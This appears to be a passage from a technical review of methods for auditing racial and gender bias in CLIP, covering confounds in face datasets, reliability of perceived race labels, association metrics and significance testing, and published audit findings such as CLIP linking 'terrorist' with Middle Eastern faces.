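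In CausalFace, the neutral prompt "a photo of a person" was significantly closer to images of Asian women than to those of any other group, and significantly further from images of Black men than from those of any other group. The starting face also mattered, since similarities to this prompt correlated at 0.26 to 0.66 between two groups' versions of the same faces. Comparing versions of the same face therefore removes some of the noise that comes from differences between starting faces.

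### When smiling looks like race

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 photographs of people from each of two racial groups, and the similarity CLIP computes between a photograph and the text "a photo of a friendly person" depends only on whether the person is smiling.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling faces | 700 | 400 |
| Average similarity, smiling | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Average similarity, not smiling | 0.220 | 0.220 |
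| Average similarity, all faces | 0.234 | 0.228 |

Group A comes out 0.006 "friendlier", although race has no effect at all. With matching, the auditor pairs each face in one group with a face in the other that has the same expression. There are enough faces for 400 smiling pairs and 300 unsmiling ones, and the average gap within pairs is zero. Regression gets the same answer without discarding any photographs, by fitting

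similarity = 0.220 + 0.020 × (1 if smiling) + 0.000 × (1 if in group A)

Both methods require labeling which faces are smiling. Suppose the auditor uses a classifier that mislabels 10% of smiling faces and 10% of non-smiling faces. Of the faces it labels as smiling, 95% are actually smiling in group A but only 86% in group B. This leaves a gap between the groups of about 0.002 among faces labeled as smiling and 0.003 among the rest, so between a third and a half of the false difference remains after the correction.

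A single adjusted number can also hide a real difference. Suppose smiling raises scores from 0.220 to 0.240 in group A and twice as much, from 0.210 to 0.250, in group B. Group A then scores 0.010 higher among unsmiling faces and 0.010 lower among smiling ones, so the average gap is zero if half the matched sample is smiling. Black women's competence scores in CausalFace follow this pattern, lowest with a frown and highest with a smile, so an auditor should report the gap at each level of smiling.

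Beards and headscarves are harder to handle than smiling and blur, which few people would consider part of race. If CLIP places bearded faces near "terrorist", comparing bearded Middle Eastern men only with bearded White men tests whether race matters beyond the beard. But the beard may be part of the stereotype, and a search of ordinary photographs would still return mostly Middle Eastern men if more of them have beards. Both the matched and unmatched gaps are worth reporting because they measure different things.

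### Generated faces and edited photographs

Generated faces have their own confounds. Liang and colleagues warn that changing one feature can alter others or leave visible flaws, and that changing several at once makes this worse. They asked nine people to rate each image, and the ratings broadly matched the intended changes. The raters judged more than 70% of the images in every group to be likely or certainly real. Hausladen and colleagues still found small differences between the images. Backgrounds were slightly darker for women than for men, and they were lightest behind Asian faces and darkest behind White ones. Smiling faces also differed slightly in brightness, but correcting this had little effect on the scores.

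The "Black" direction in the generator's space leads towards whatever the race classifier labels as Black. Because this direction is the normal to the classifier's decision boundary, it can also include unrelated features. The set has no Middle Eastern faces, so it can't be used to test their association with "terrorist". Its 18,000 images come from only 100 starting faces, so they hold much less independent information than photographs of 18,000 people.

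A newer approach starts from real photographs and edits only the face. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose eight photographs for each of six occupations. They had an image-editing model produce ten versions of each, covering five races, including Middle Eastern, and two genders, and instructed it to preserve the clothes, background, pose, lighting and expression. In their checks, 97.9% of the 480 images showed the intended race and gender.

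They tested chat models, which answer questions about a picture, rather than CLIP, but their results show how uncontrolled photographs can affect the measured differences between groups. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess people's salaries and measured how far the answers for each group departed from the overall distribution, where 0 means no departure. For Middle Eastern people, the figure was 25.8 with ordinary photographs from an earlier benchmark and 2.1 with the edited ones. For Black people, it fell from 19.4 to 3.9. But when the question was about education, the figure for Black people rose from 2.5 to 4.9, so context may also hide a difference. The two sets of photographs show different people, so these changes can't be attributed to context alone.

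An auditor could run CLIP on the same images and subtract the scores of the two versions of each original photograph. The desk or the stethoscope would contribute about equally to both scores. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that edits can shift apparent age, expression or hair, and a woman's face may end up on a man's body. With only 48 original photographs, a few odd ones could also affect the results a good deal.

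### How far to trust the labels

The race and gender labels in FairFace record how people look to strangers. Al Sahili and colleagues describe its racial categories as self-identified, but Kärkkäinen and Joo had three crowd workers judge each face and accepted any label that at least two of them chose. If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the face, and it was discarded if they also disagreed. A classifier trained on the initial labels was then used to flag doubtful cases for people to check again.

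Perceived race is an unreliable measurement. Two people labelled 648 pictures for Girrbach and colleagues' study of LAION-400M's captions, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The study's classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well, with a kappa of 0.638. Disagreement was high among White, Latino and Middle Eastern labels, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian ones. These figures may overstate agreement, because the classifier's labels determined which pictures the annotators saw.

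On photographs from Twitter, news media and protests, the classifier that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on FairFace correctly classified 93% of White faces but only 25% of Latino and 38% of Southeast Asian ones. These results give reason to doubt their claim that Latino is a race "which can be judged from the facial appearance". Auditors who label their own photographs with such a classifier can expect errors on Latino and Southeast Asian faces. Hausladen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by merging East and Southeast Asian faces and leaving out Latino ones.

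Perceived gender is much more consistent. Girrbach and colleagues found no cases in which their classifier chose "male" and the annotators chose "female", or the reverse. The disagreements that did occur involved people who were hard to see and pictures with several people. The classifier sometimes relied on clothing when little else was visible. However, all four probe sets have only two gender labels, so a non-binary person gets one of them or is absent. Chen and colleagues tried an androgynous version of their faces, but only as a pilot.

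Random labelling errors shrink a gap. If a share a of the faces labelled as group A belong in group B, and a share b of those labelled B belong in A, then

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

If 20% of the faces in each group are mislabeled, a true gap of 0.010 is measured as 0.006. An audit could therefore find a weaker association for Latino faces than for Black faces only because annotators are less sure who is Latino.

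If annotators' errors in labeling race depend on how a face looks, they can create a gap between groups even when race has no effect. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 Middle Eastern men and 1,000 White men, with half of each group bearded. Suppose a beard adds 0.010 to the similarity with "militant" and race adds nothing. If annotators label 100 of the clean-shaven Middle Eastern men as White and 100 of the bearded White men as Middle Eastern, the "Middle Eastern" group will have 600 bearded men and the "White" group 400, which creates a gap of 0.002 in average similarity. Removing the faces that annotators disagree about doesn't solve this, because the remaining faces are those that best fit the annotators' idea of each group.

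## Computing an association score and its uncertainty

CLIP's encoders give one cosine similarity for each pair of prompt and face. In the audit by Hamidieh and colleagues, 374 prompts and about 87,000 FairFace images give more than 32 million cosines. An auditor has to reduce the cosines for each word to one or two numbers, and the choice of method can change the conclusion.

| Measure | What it measures | Value at parity | Range |
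| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw difference | How much nearer a word lies to one group's faces than to all others, on average | 0 | Depends on the distance between the group averages |
| C-ASC | The raw difference relative to the spread of all faces | 0 | ±2 for one of two equal groups, ±2.86 for one of seven |
| Four-set effect size | How far two groups differ in their lean towards one set of words over another | 0 | −2 to 2 |
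| Normalised entropy | How evenly the top k results divide among the groups | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| MaxSkew | How far the most favoured group exceeds its target share of the top k | 0 | 0 to ln(number of groups), for equal targets |
| NDKL | How far the whole ranking departs from the target shares, with most weight on the top | Close to 0 | 0 to ln(number of groups), for equal targets |
| Harm rate | How often a harmful label is a face's best match | None | 0 to 100% |

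### Differences between averages

The raw difference for a prompt c and a group G is

Δ(c, G) = (average of cos(c, x) over faces x in G) − (average of cos(c, x) over all other faces)

The raw difference is zero exactly when the word is on average equally close to both sets of faces. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that a difference of this kind can't exceed the distance between the two group averages, so raw differences are hard to compare across models.

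Hamidieh and colleagues divide the difference by a standard deviation and call the result C-ASC:

C-ASC(c, G) = Δ(c, G) / (standard deviation of cos(c, x) over all faces)

A difference of 0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.015 gives a score of 0.4. If more varied lighting in the photographs raised the standard deviation to 0.020, the same difference would give a score of 0.3. C-ASC therefore makes words comparable within one set of faces, but a lower score on another set may only mean that its photographs vary more.

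Psychologists conventionally call effect sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large. Those labels are meant for a formula that divides by the spread within groups. C-ASC divides by the spread over all faces, which includes the gap between the groups, so a larger gap also increases the divisor and this limits the score. For a group that makes up a share p of the faces, C-ASC can't exceed 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is why the table gives different limits for gender and race.

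### Two groups and two sets of words

The four-set association test compares two sets of images, X and Y, on two sets of prompts, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each image x, the auditor computes

s(x) = (average of cos(x, a) over A) − (average of cos(x, b) over B)

which is positive if the image lies nearer to the pleasant words. The effect size is

d = [(average of s over X) − (average of s over Y)] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

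Suppose the four images in X have values of 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, and the four in Y have 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.00. The averages are 0.03 and 0.01, the standard deviation of all eight values is 0.0122, and d is 1.63. This is a very large effect, even though no image in Y is nearer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones. Dividing every value by 100 would leave d at 1.63, so d also doesn't measure how big the differences in cosine are.

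Schröder and colleagues proved that d reaches its limits of −2 and 2 only when all the images within each set have the same value. Less variation within the sets makes d larger, even if the averages stay the same. In the example, moving the outermost images of each set 0.01 further from their average lowers d from 1.63 to 1.15. They also showed that d can be zero when associations exist. If X and Y each contain one image at 0.04 and one at −0.04, the averages are equal and d is zero, although every image has a strong association in one direction or the other.

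Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, proposed a three-level version of the test that reports more than a single effect size. Level 1 is the usual effect size. Level 2 gives each group its own effect size. It computes the group's average cosine with each word, then takes the mean for the pleasant words minus the mean for the unpleasant words and divides by the standard deviation across all the words. Level 3 lists the four underlying average cosines and their standard deviations. Each of the two groups can lean towards A, B or neither, so there are nine possible patterns.

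Wolfe and colleagues' example of age comes from word vectors, not CLIP. The Level 1 effect size for young people's names against old people's names was 1.21 in favour of the young. Level 2 shows that both groups lean towards pleasant words, with scores of 1.09 for the young names and 0.94 for the old, which the Level 1 score alone doesn't reveal. Of the ten classic tests they repeated, only flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons had the two groups leaning towards opposite sets of words.

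They also ran five tests on one of OpenAI's CLIP models, using pictures for the groups and words for the attributes. With bare words, the race test gave an effect size of 1.05 in favour of White people. With the same words in the prompt "a picture that brings to mind [word]", it gave −1.20, in favour of Black people. Both results were statistically significant. At Level 2, the pictures of both groups lay nearer to the unpleasant words with either wording. The reversal came from very small differences between the groups, since at Level 3 the gap between pleasant and unpleasant words was the same for both to two decimal places (−0.02 with bare words and −0.01 with the prompt).

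Level 2 has its own weakness in CLIP, because the modality gap can put most pictures nearer to the unpleasant words regardless of content. Pictures of flowers lay nearer to the pleasant words in the same experiment, so the gap doesn't determine every result. An auditor would still need to compare the groups with pictures of something neutral before concluding that CLIP associates both groups with unpleasantness.

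Level 3 can also show that cosine similarity is the wrong measure. In the smallest GPT-2 language model, the average cosines between sets of words were all between 0.97 and 0.99. Almost all the vectors point the same way, and Wolfe and colleagues suggest not relying on effect sizes computed from them. They did not draw this conclusion about CLIP, where the averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.18.

Researchers disagree about whether the four-set test suits CLIP. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, tried it for gender and rejected it because the effect size had opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace, and small changes to the template produced both positive and negative results on each dataset. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, used it for 26 tests on each of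 131 CLIP models. About 79% of the 3,406 effect sizes had the direction that earlier research on people would predict. Replacing the pleasant and unpleasant stimuli with ones that people had rated reduced the variance of the effect sizes by only 4.8% overall, but by 34% in the text-only tests.

The two positions are compatible. Errors that reverse individual results can largely cancel over thousands of tests, so the four-set score may be good enough to compare kinds of training data. But an auditor who has one model and one question can't average out the errors this way.

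### Shares of the top results

Berg and colleagues turned instead to measures of search rankings. The simplest is each group's share of the top k images. Hamidieh and colleagues summarise these shares, p₁ to pₙ for n groups, by normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

Normalised entropy is 1 when every group has an equal share of the top 100 results and 0 when all 100 come from one group. It doesn't identify the favoured group, so a search that returns only men and one that returns only women both score 0. This is useful for averaging over many words, because opposite biases can't cancel, but the auditor still has to report the shares to show which group is favoured.

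Skew does identify the group. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, defined it for job candidates as

Skew(G) = ln(G's share of the top k / G's target share)

The logarithm puts a group with twice its target share as far from zero as a group with half its target share. In the paper's example, men are 40% of the qualified candidates but 20 of the top 100, so their skew is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The paper gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. MaxSkew is the largest skew of any group. Audits on balanced sets of faces usually use equal target shares.

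MaxSkew depends on k and takes no account of order within the top k. NDKL, short for normalised discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence, covers the whole ranking. At each position i, the auditor takes the group shares among the first i images and computes their divergence from the target shares:

KL(i) = sum over groups of (share in the first i) × ln(share in the first i / target share)

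NDKL is the weighted average of these divergences, where position i has weight 1/log₂(i + 1). For example, suppose a search ranks two men above two women, and the target is an equal share of each. The divergences are 0.69, 0.69, 0.06 and 0, so NDKL is 0.45. If men and women alternate, NDKL is 0.28, although the search still returns two of each. With equal targets, NDKL can't reach zero because the first image always belongs to one group. Ranking the two women first would also give 0.45, so NDKL, like normalised entropy, doesn't show which group is favoured.

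Berg and colleagues found MaxSkew and NDKL more consistent than the four-set test across models, sets of faces and wordings. Part of that consistency arises because neither measure can change sign. If a new template changed the top 1,000 from 60% men to 60% women, MaxSkew would be 0.18 both times.

The number of groups also affects MaxSkew, which can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, with two equal groups but can reach 1.95 with seven. For one CLIP model, Berg and colleagues report an average MaxSkew of 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race over the top 1,000 FairFace images, and describe the racial bias as more than twice the gender bias. As a fraction of the maximum, however, the gender skew is larger, at 34% against 28%. Neither comparison is clearly right, so MaxSkew is better used to compare words or models on the same attribute.

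### The share of faces with a harmful label

In a labelling test, the harm rate is the share of all faces whose best-matching label is a harmful one, such as "thief". Computing this share within each group shows whether some groups receive harmful labels more often than others.

Al Sahili and colleagues compare two groups by dividing the difference between their rates by the lower rate. They call this "Max Skew", although it is not the logarithm that Geyik and colleagues defined. If 12% of one group and 8% of another receive a crime-related label, the relative gap is

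(0.12 − 0.08) / 0.08 = 0.50

Rates of 12% and 8% give a relative gap of 0.50, and so do rates of 0.12% and 0.08%. With 10,000 faces in each group, the first pair means 1,200 faces against 800, a difference far larger than chance would explain. The second pair means 12 faces against 8, and a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if both groups had the same underlying rate. The relative gap is also undefined if the lower rate is zero.

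An auditor should report the harm rate beside the relative gap, as Al Sahili and colleagues do. On FairFace, the larger of their two OpenAI models gave crime-related labels to 13% of faces, with a relative gap of 0.23 between men and women. An open model of the same size, trained on two billion image–text pairs, gave them to 3% of faces, with a gap of 2.65. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the rates for the two genders are roughly 12% and 14% in the OpenAI model and 1% and 5% in the open one. The OpenAI model therefore gave harmful labels to a larger share of both men and women, despite its much smaller gap.

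### How a moderate score can fill a search page

The same cosines can give a moderate C-ASC and a top 100 that consists almost entirely of one group. The following hypothetical calculation assumes seven groups of equal size, one of which has a C-ASC of 1.05. It also assumes that similarities within each group are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the other six groups have the same average similarity.

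1. The auditor first converts the score into units of the spread within a group. If the gap in those units is δ, the variance over all faces is 1 + (1/7)(6/7)δ². Solving δ/√(1 + 0.122δ²) = 1.05 gives δ = 1.13.
2. The difference between a random member and a random non-member then has an average of 1.13 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. It is above zero with a probability of about 79%, so the non-member scores higher about one time in five.
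3. Among 87,000 faces there are about 12,430 members and 74,570 non-members.
4. Exactly 100 faces lie above a cut-off 3.58 standard deviations above the non-members' average. This cut-off is only 2.46 standard deviations above the members' average.
5. About 0.70% of members score above it, which is 87 faces. Only 0.017% of non-members do, which is 13 faces.

A group with one seventh of the faces therefore takes 87 of the top 100 places. If the other groups split the remaining places evenly, MaxSkew is 1.81 out of a possible 1.95, and normalised entropy is 0.32.

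The group's share falls as the auditor goes further down the ranking, to just under three quarters of the top 1,000 and 46% of the top 10,000. It also depends on the size of the collection. In FairFace's validation set of about 11,000 images, the same score would give the group about 75 of the top 100. Audits that report a "top 100" are therefore comparable only if they search collections of similar size.

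A group can also be over-represented among the highest-scoring faces when its C-ASC is zero. Suppose the group's average similarity equals everyone else's but its standard deviation is 20% larger. More of its faces then have extreme scores, so the group takes about 48 of the top 100 places and is just as over-represented among the lowest 100.

Real similarities may not follow a normal distribution, especially in the extreme tail that determines the top 100 results. An auditor therefore can't infer the make-up of a search page from C-ASC, or the typical difference between groups from a search page. Each group's share of the top results matters for a search engine because users seldom look further. For comparing typical members of two groups, the probability that a member of one group outscores a member of the other is more informative, and it is easier to understand than an effect size.

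### Permutation tests

Even if race had no effect on CLIP's embeddings, two groups of faces would rarely have exactly the same average similarity to a word. A permutation test estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the faces, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as large as the real one. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that the test guards against cases where random divisions of the same items would also give large effects.

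There are 70 ways to divide the eight images in the earlier example into two sets of four. Only two of them, the real division and the one that swaps the two images with a value of 0.02, give an effect size of at least 1.63. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. With so few images, even a very large effect is only modestly significant. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out more generally that a larger effect size does not guarantee greater significance.

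CLIP audits usually have the opposite problem. Chance variation in a difference between averages has a standard error of

(standard deviation within groups) × √(1/number of members + 1/number of non-members)

With 12,430 members and 74,570 non-members, the standard error is 0.0097 standard deviations. A C-ASC of 0.02 is about two standard errors from zero, so it is significant at the 5% level. But a random member would outscore a random non-member only 50.6% of the time, and if scores are normally distributed, the group would have about 15 of the top 100 places instead of 14. Four times as many images would halve the standard error, so with enough images almost any difference becomes significant, which shows only that the difference is probably not zero.

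Several details affect whether the p-value is correct:

- The original four-set statistic subtracts one sum from another, which assumes that X and Y are the same size. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) adapts it to sets of different sizes.
- The usual test is one-sided. *Global Voices, Local Biases* interprets a p-value above 0.95 with a negative effect size as a significant association in the opposite direction. An auditor who accepts either direction on this basis has a 10% chance of a false alarm, not 5%.
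- Shuffling assumes that the images are independent. With CausalFace, the auditor should therefore swap labels between versions of the same starting face and treat the collection as a set of 100.

A small p-value also doesn't identify the cause of a difference. If one group smiles more, shuffling the labels breaks the link with smiling as well as with race, and the test will give a significant result.

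### Bootstrap intervals over faces and over words

A bootstrap estimates how much a score might change with other faces from the same source. From a set of 10,000 faces, the auditor draws 10,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the score again. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the uncertainty interval.

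Auditors often want to draw conclusions about a concept such as warmth, which makes the words a sample as well as the faces. Suppose six adjectives for warmth give standardised differences between two groups of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, −0.05 and −0.20, with an average of 0.10. With 10,000 faces in each group, an interval over faces runs from about 0.07 to 0.13. An interval that treats the six adjectives as a sample of possible words for warmth runs from about −0.10 to 0.30. Conclusions about warmth in general should use the wider interval, which includes zero, because the narrower one applies only to the average of these six words.

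Six words are too few for an ordinary bootstrap. There are only 462 different ways to draw six words from six with replacement, and the resulting standard error is about 9% too small on average. The interval above instead uses the t distribution, which allows for small samples. Wolfe and colleagues require at least eight stimuli for each concept. Adding words is the better remedy, since adding faces does not narrow an interval over words.

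Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that many published significance tests have this fault in a less visible form. The tests average each target word's similarity over all the attribute words and treat the averages as raw data. This discards the variation among attribute words, so the results look more certain than they are. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated data from a model with no bias and found that such methods could easily produce results similar to the published ones.

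Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model that keeps every pair of words as a separate observation and estimates associations at several levels, from single words to whole groups. They also added lists of neutral words for comparison. On real word vectors, the intervals were fairly wide, and the differences between stereotyped and neutral words were not very large. For CLIP, a similar model could treat every cosine between a face and a prompt as a separate observation and estimate separate effects for the group, word, template and individual face.

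Resampling faces or words doesn't measure variation between training runs. The intervals from an audit of one trained CLIP model therefore don't show how much the association score would change if someone repeated the same training procedure.

### Testing hundreds of words

Hamidieh and colleagues' 374 words and seven racial groups make 2,618 comparisons. If CLIP had no racial associations, about 131 of them would still be significant at the 5% level. Search results also vary by chance. With seven equal groups, a given race will take at least 25 of the top 100 places by chance in about 0.3% of searches, or about eight times in 2,618 comparisons. In a typical search, the group with the most places will have about 19 of the top 100 by chance, for a MaxSkew of about 0.3.

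There are three common corrections:

1. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so that the chance of even one false alarm stays below 5%. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/2,618, or 0.000019. A permutation test needs more than 52,000 shuffles to reach a p-value that small.
2. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported associations. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank/2,618, and reports everything up to it. This suits a broad search for words that deserve a closer look.
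3. A permutation test can use the largest score. After each shuffle, the auditor computes all 2,618 scores and keeps only the highest. A real score passes if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This is usually less strict than Bonferroni, because it takes account of overlap between words such as "criminal" and "felon".

None of these corrections removes trivially small differences. With 87,000 faces, a C-ASC of about 0.04 passes even the Bonferroni threshold, although a random group member outscores a random non-member only 51% of the time. The auditor also needs to set a minimum effect size, preferably before seeing the results. The corrections matter more for top-100 counts, rare labels and small subgroups, where chance variation is larger.

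Reporting only the highest-scoring word in each category creates another bias. The taxonomy has about 37 words per category. If none of them had a real association with a group, but quirks of the template shifted each word's score with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the 37 scores would still be about 0.21 on average. More faces wouldn't reduce this bias, because the template affects all of them. The auditor can check for it by rescoring the top word with templates that weren't used to choose it.

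## What audits found for terrorist, CEO and other words

OpenAI audited CLIP in 2021, the year it released the model. Agarwal and colleagues took 10,000 FairFace images and gave each one whichever of 21 labels CLIP placed nearest to it. Fourteen of the labels named a race and a gender. Three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The table gives the percentage of each group's faces that received a harmful label.

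| Group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP assigned non-human labels to 4.9% of all images but to 14.4% of Black faces (confidence interval 12.6% to 16.4%). The rate was below 8% for every other group. If the seven groups were about the same size, Black faces made up about a seventh of the images but about two fifths of those given a non-human label. CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces.

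About 18% of people under 20 received a crime label, compared with about 12% of those between 20 and 60. None of the available labels described a young person, so Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" and ran the test again. Among 10- to 19-year-olds, the share with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties, it fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%. Adding a label doesn't change any embedding, so the teenagers' faces were as close to "criminal" as before, but about half of those that had received harmful labels now matched "child" more closely.

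### Who counts as "a person"

White faces received crime labels more often than Black faces did, and about nineteen times as often as East Asian faces did, which doesn't match the usual racial stereotype.

The other labels on the list may explain some of this, since CLIP assigns "criminal" only when it matches an image better than all fourteen demographic labels do. If the label for White men matches their images poorly, CLIP will assign them crime labels more often, even if White faces are no closer to "criminal" than other faces are.

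Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP has a default kind of person. Linguists call a word "marked" if it adds something to a default form, as "lioness" does to "lion". For each face, Wolfe and Caliskan ranked the plain label "a photo of a person" against labels for the seven FairFace races. The plain label matched best for 47.9% of White faces, less than 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and at most 5.0% of Black, Indian, Latino, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces.

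Competition between labels is probably only part of the explanation. A weak label for White people would help to explain why so many White faces received crime labels, and a strong label for East Asian people would explain why so few East Asian faces did. But this wouldn't explain why Indian faces, which seldom matched "person" best, received crime labels almost as often as White faces. Wolfe and Caliskan also used a smaller CLIP model than OpenAI's audit did.

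The racial pattern can be very different with other labels and pictures. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas et al., 2024) tested models on more than 70,000 videos of people who had reported their own age and gender. The models were four to seven times as likely to give harmful labels to people with darker skin as to people with lighter skin.

Wolfe and Caliskan repeated their test with labels for gender and age. CLIP ranked "a photo of a person" above both gender labels for about 27% of male faces and 15% of female ones. It ranked the same caption above all nine age labels for 59.0% of people in their thirties but only 6.7% of people over 70. Women over 40 were more likely than men of the same age to receive an age label. These percentages can be compared between groups but not between attributes, because "person" was tested against seven labels for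 race, two for gender and nine for age.

Wolfe and Caliskan also looked for a cause in the image embeddings. For each group they computed self-similarity, the average cosine between two different faces from that group. This measures how tightly the faces cluster, and in a large group it almost equals the squared length of the group's average embedding. Self-similarity was 0.573 for White faces and above 0.62 for Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. When they divided the faces into 126 groups by race, gender and age, the ten loosest clusters were all male, and six of them were White. They interpret tight clustering as a sign that CLIP responds strongly to what a group's members share. The photographs of some groups could also just be more alike, in lighting or background for instance, and self-similarity can't distinguish between the two explanations.

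CLIP may also treat White people as the default for nationality. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how CLIP filters training data, cites Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP associates images of White people more strongly with being "American".

### The 374 words of So-B-IT

Labelling tests cover only a few words at a time. Hamidieh and colleagues instead used image search with a much longer list, the Social Bias Implications Taxonomy (So-B-IT). They took words from earlier research on bias, asked the language model GPT-3.5 for more, and kept about 40% of its suggestions. The list's categories include appearance, behaviour, education and wealth, criminal justice, healthcare, politics, religion and occupation. They acknowledge that their choices have a Western slant.

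They ran the list on four models:

- OpenAI's smaller transformer model.
- An OpenCLIP model, which is an open version of CLIP trained on two billion pairs from LAION.
- FaceCLIP, trained on the part of LAION-400M that shows faces.
- DebiasCLIP, which Berg and colleagues had adjusted to reduce gender bias.

For each word, Hamidieh and colleagues measured how evenly the top 100 faces divided among the groups, then averaged the results by category. The gender split was by far the most uneven for occupations, while the race split was most uneven for religion, politics and education. Of the four models, OpenCLIP had the most even results for race and the least even for gender, and DebiasCLIP had the reverse.

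The published scores for single words come from the OpenCLIP model. The next table lists, for each of five racial groups, the crime-related word with the highest C-ASC and the highest-scoring word in any category. The third column estimates how often a random member of the group would score higher than a random non-member on the crime word, assuming similarities are normally distributed with the same spread in every group.

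| Group | Top crime word | Member outscores non-member | Top word in any category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | psychopath (0.32) | 59% | attorney (0.87) |
| Black | felon (0.37) | 60% | porter (0.48) |
| Latino | gang-related (0.20) | 56% | undocumented (0.64) |
| Middle Eastern | terrorist (1.05) | 79% | terrorist (1.11) |
| East Asian | abnormal (0.40) | 61% | oriental (1.14) |

Apart from "terrorist", the crime words have modest scores. "Felon" tops the list for Black faces, but on this estimate a Black face would outscore a random other face only 60% of the time. Under the same assumptions, Black faces would still take about 36 of the top 100 places in a search for "felon", compared with 14 at parity.

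The score for "gang-related" is less reliable because it is the highest of a few dozen crime words. With that many scores, quirks of the prompt template could push the highest one to about 0.2 even without a real association. "Undocumented" scored 0.64, which is much stronger evidence of a stereotype about Latino people.

"Oriental" has the highest score in the table, but it is an old word for East Asian people, so a model that had learned only its meaning would still place it near East Asian faces. The word is offensive, and perhaps a search engine shouldn't accept it as a query. But its score doesn't mean the same thing as the score for "terrorist", which doesn't describe any group's appearance.

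The highest-scoring political word for Black faces was "populist", at −0.07, so every political word on the list was further, on average, from Black faces than from everyone else's. Searches for almost any behavioural word also returned few Black or Latino faces. Hamidieh and colleagues call this a risk of racial erasure, because software that tags photographs could leave these groups out.

The results may also have more mundane explanations. Annotators often disagree about who looks Latino, and their errors shrink every score for that group. The prompt template could explain the results for Black faces. Among CausalFace's generated faces, those of Black men lay furthest from "a photo of a person". Hamidieh and colleagues didn't subtract a neutral prompt, so if OpenCLIP has the same tendency, it lowers Black men's scores on every adjective.

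### "Terrorist", religion and nationality

"Terrorist" has two different scores for Middle Eastern faces, 1.05 under criminal justice and 1.11 under politics. Hamidieh and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they list the word only under criminal justice. The same prompt, model and faces always give the same score, so something in the procedure must have differed. The most likely explanation is the template, which produces "a photo of a terrorist" if the word is treated as a noun and "a photo of a terrorist person" if it is treated as an adjective. The difference hardly matters in practice, since it only changes the estimated chance that a Middle Eastern face outscores another face from 79% to 80%.

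"Terrorist" also scored 0.75 for men. OpenAI's model had the same association, which was again strongest for Middle Eastern men. The two models were trained on different datasets, so the association is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The religion scores don't clearly show that the link depends on an association with Islam. So-B-IT includes "muslim", "sharia" and "mujahid", but the religious word with the highest score for Middle Eastern faces was "jewish", at 1.08. "Muslim" may have scored almost as high. Still, the result suggests that CLIP may be responding to something visible, possibly a beard, that captions about several religions share.

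Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) tested religion and nationality directly in *Multi-Modal Bias*. They collected 250 Flickr photographs for each of 14 groups and used OpenAI's smaller model to compare them with 60 positive and 60 negative words. "Terrorist" was the nearest of the 120 words to the photographs for Arabs and the second nearest for Muslims, after "impoverished". It was also among the fifteen nearest for Jews, which fits the high score for "jewish" in So-B-IT. It wasn't among the fifteen nearest for Christians, Buddhists, Hindus, Americans, Mexicans or Chinese people.

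These lists can mislead because a raw similarity score for one group includes no comparison with other groups. "Unjust" and "admirable" were among the fifteen nearest words for all five religions and all four nationalities. "Undocumented" was the nearest word to the photographs for Mexicans, with a score of 22.4, but it was also on the list for Americans, with 19.6, so only the 2.8-point difference is evidence of a stereotype.

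The four-set association test provides the missing comparison. In this table, a positive effect size means that the first group's photographs are closer to the negative words than the second group's are. The largest possible effect size is 2.

| Comparison | Effect size |
| --- | --- |
| Muslim and Christian | 1.72 |
| Jewish and Christian | 1.69 |
| Muslim and Jewish | 0.47 |
| Arab and American | 1.28 |
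| Mexican and American | 1.13 |
| Chinese and American | 0.89 |

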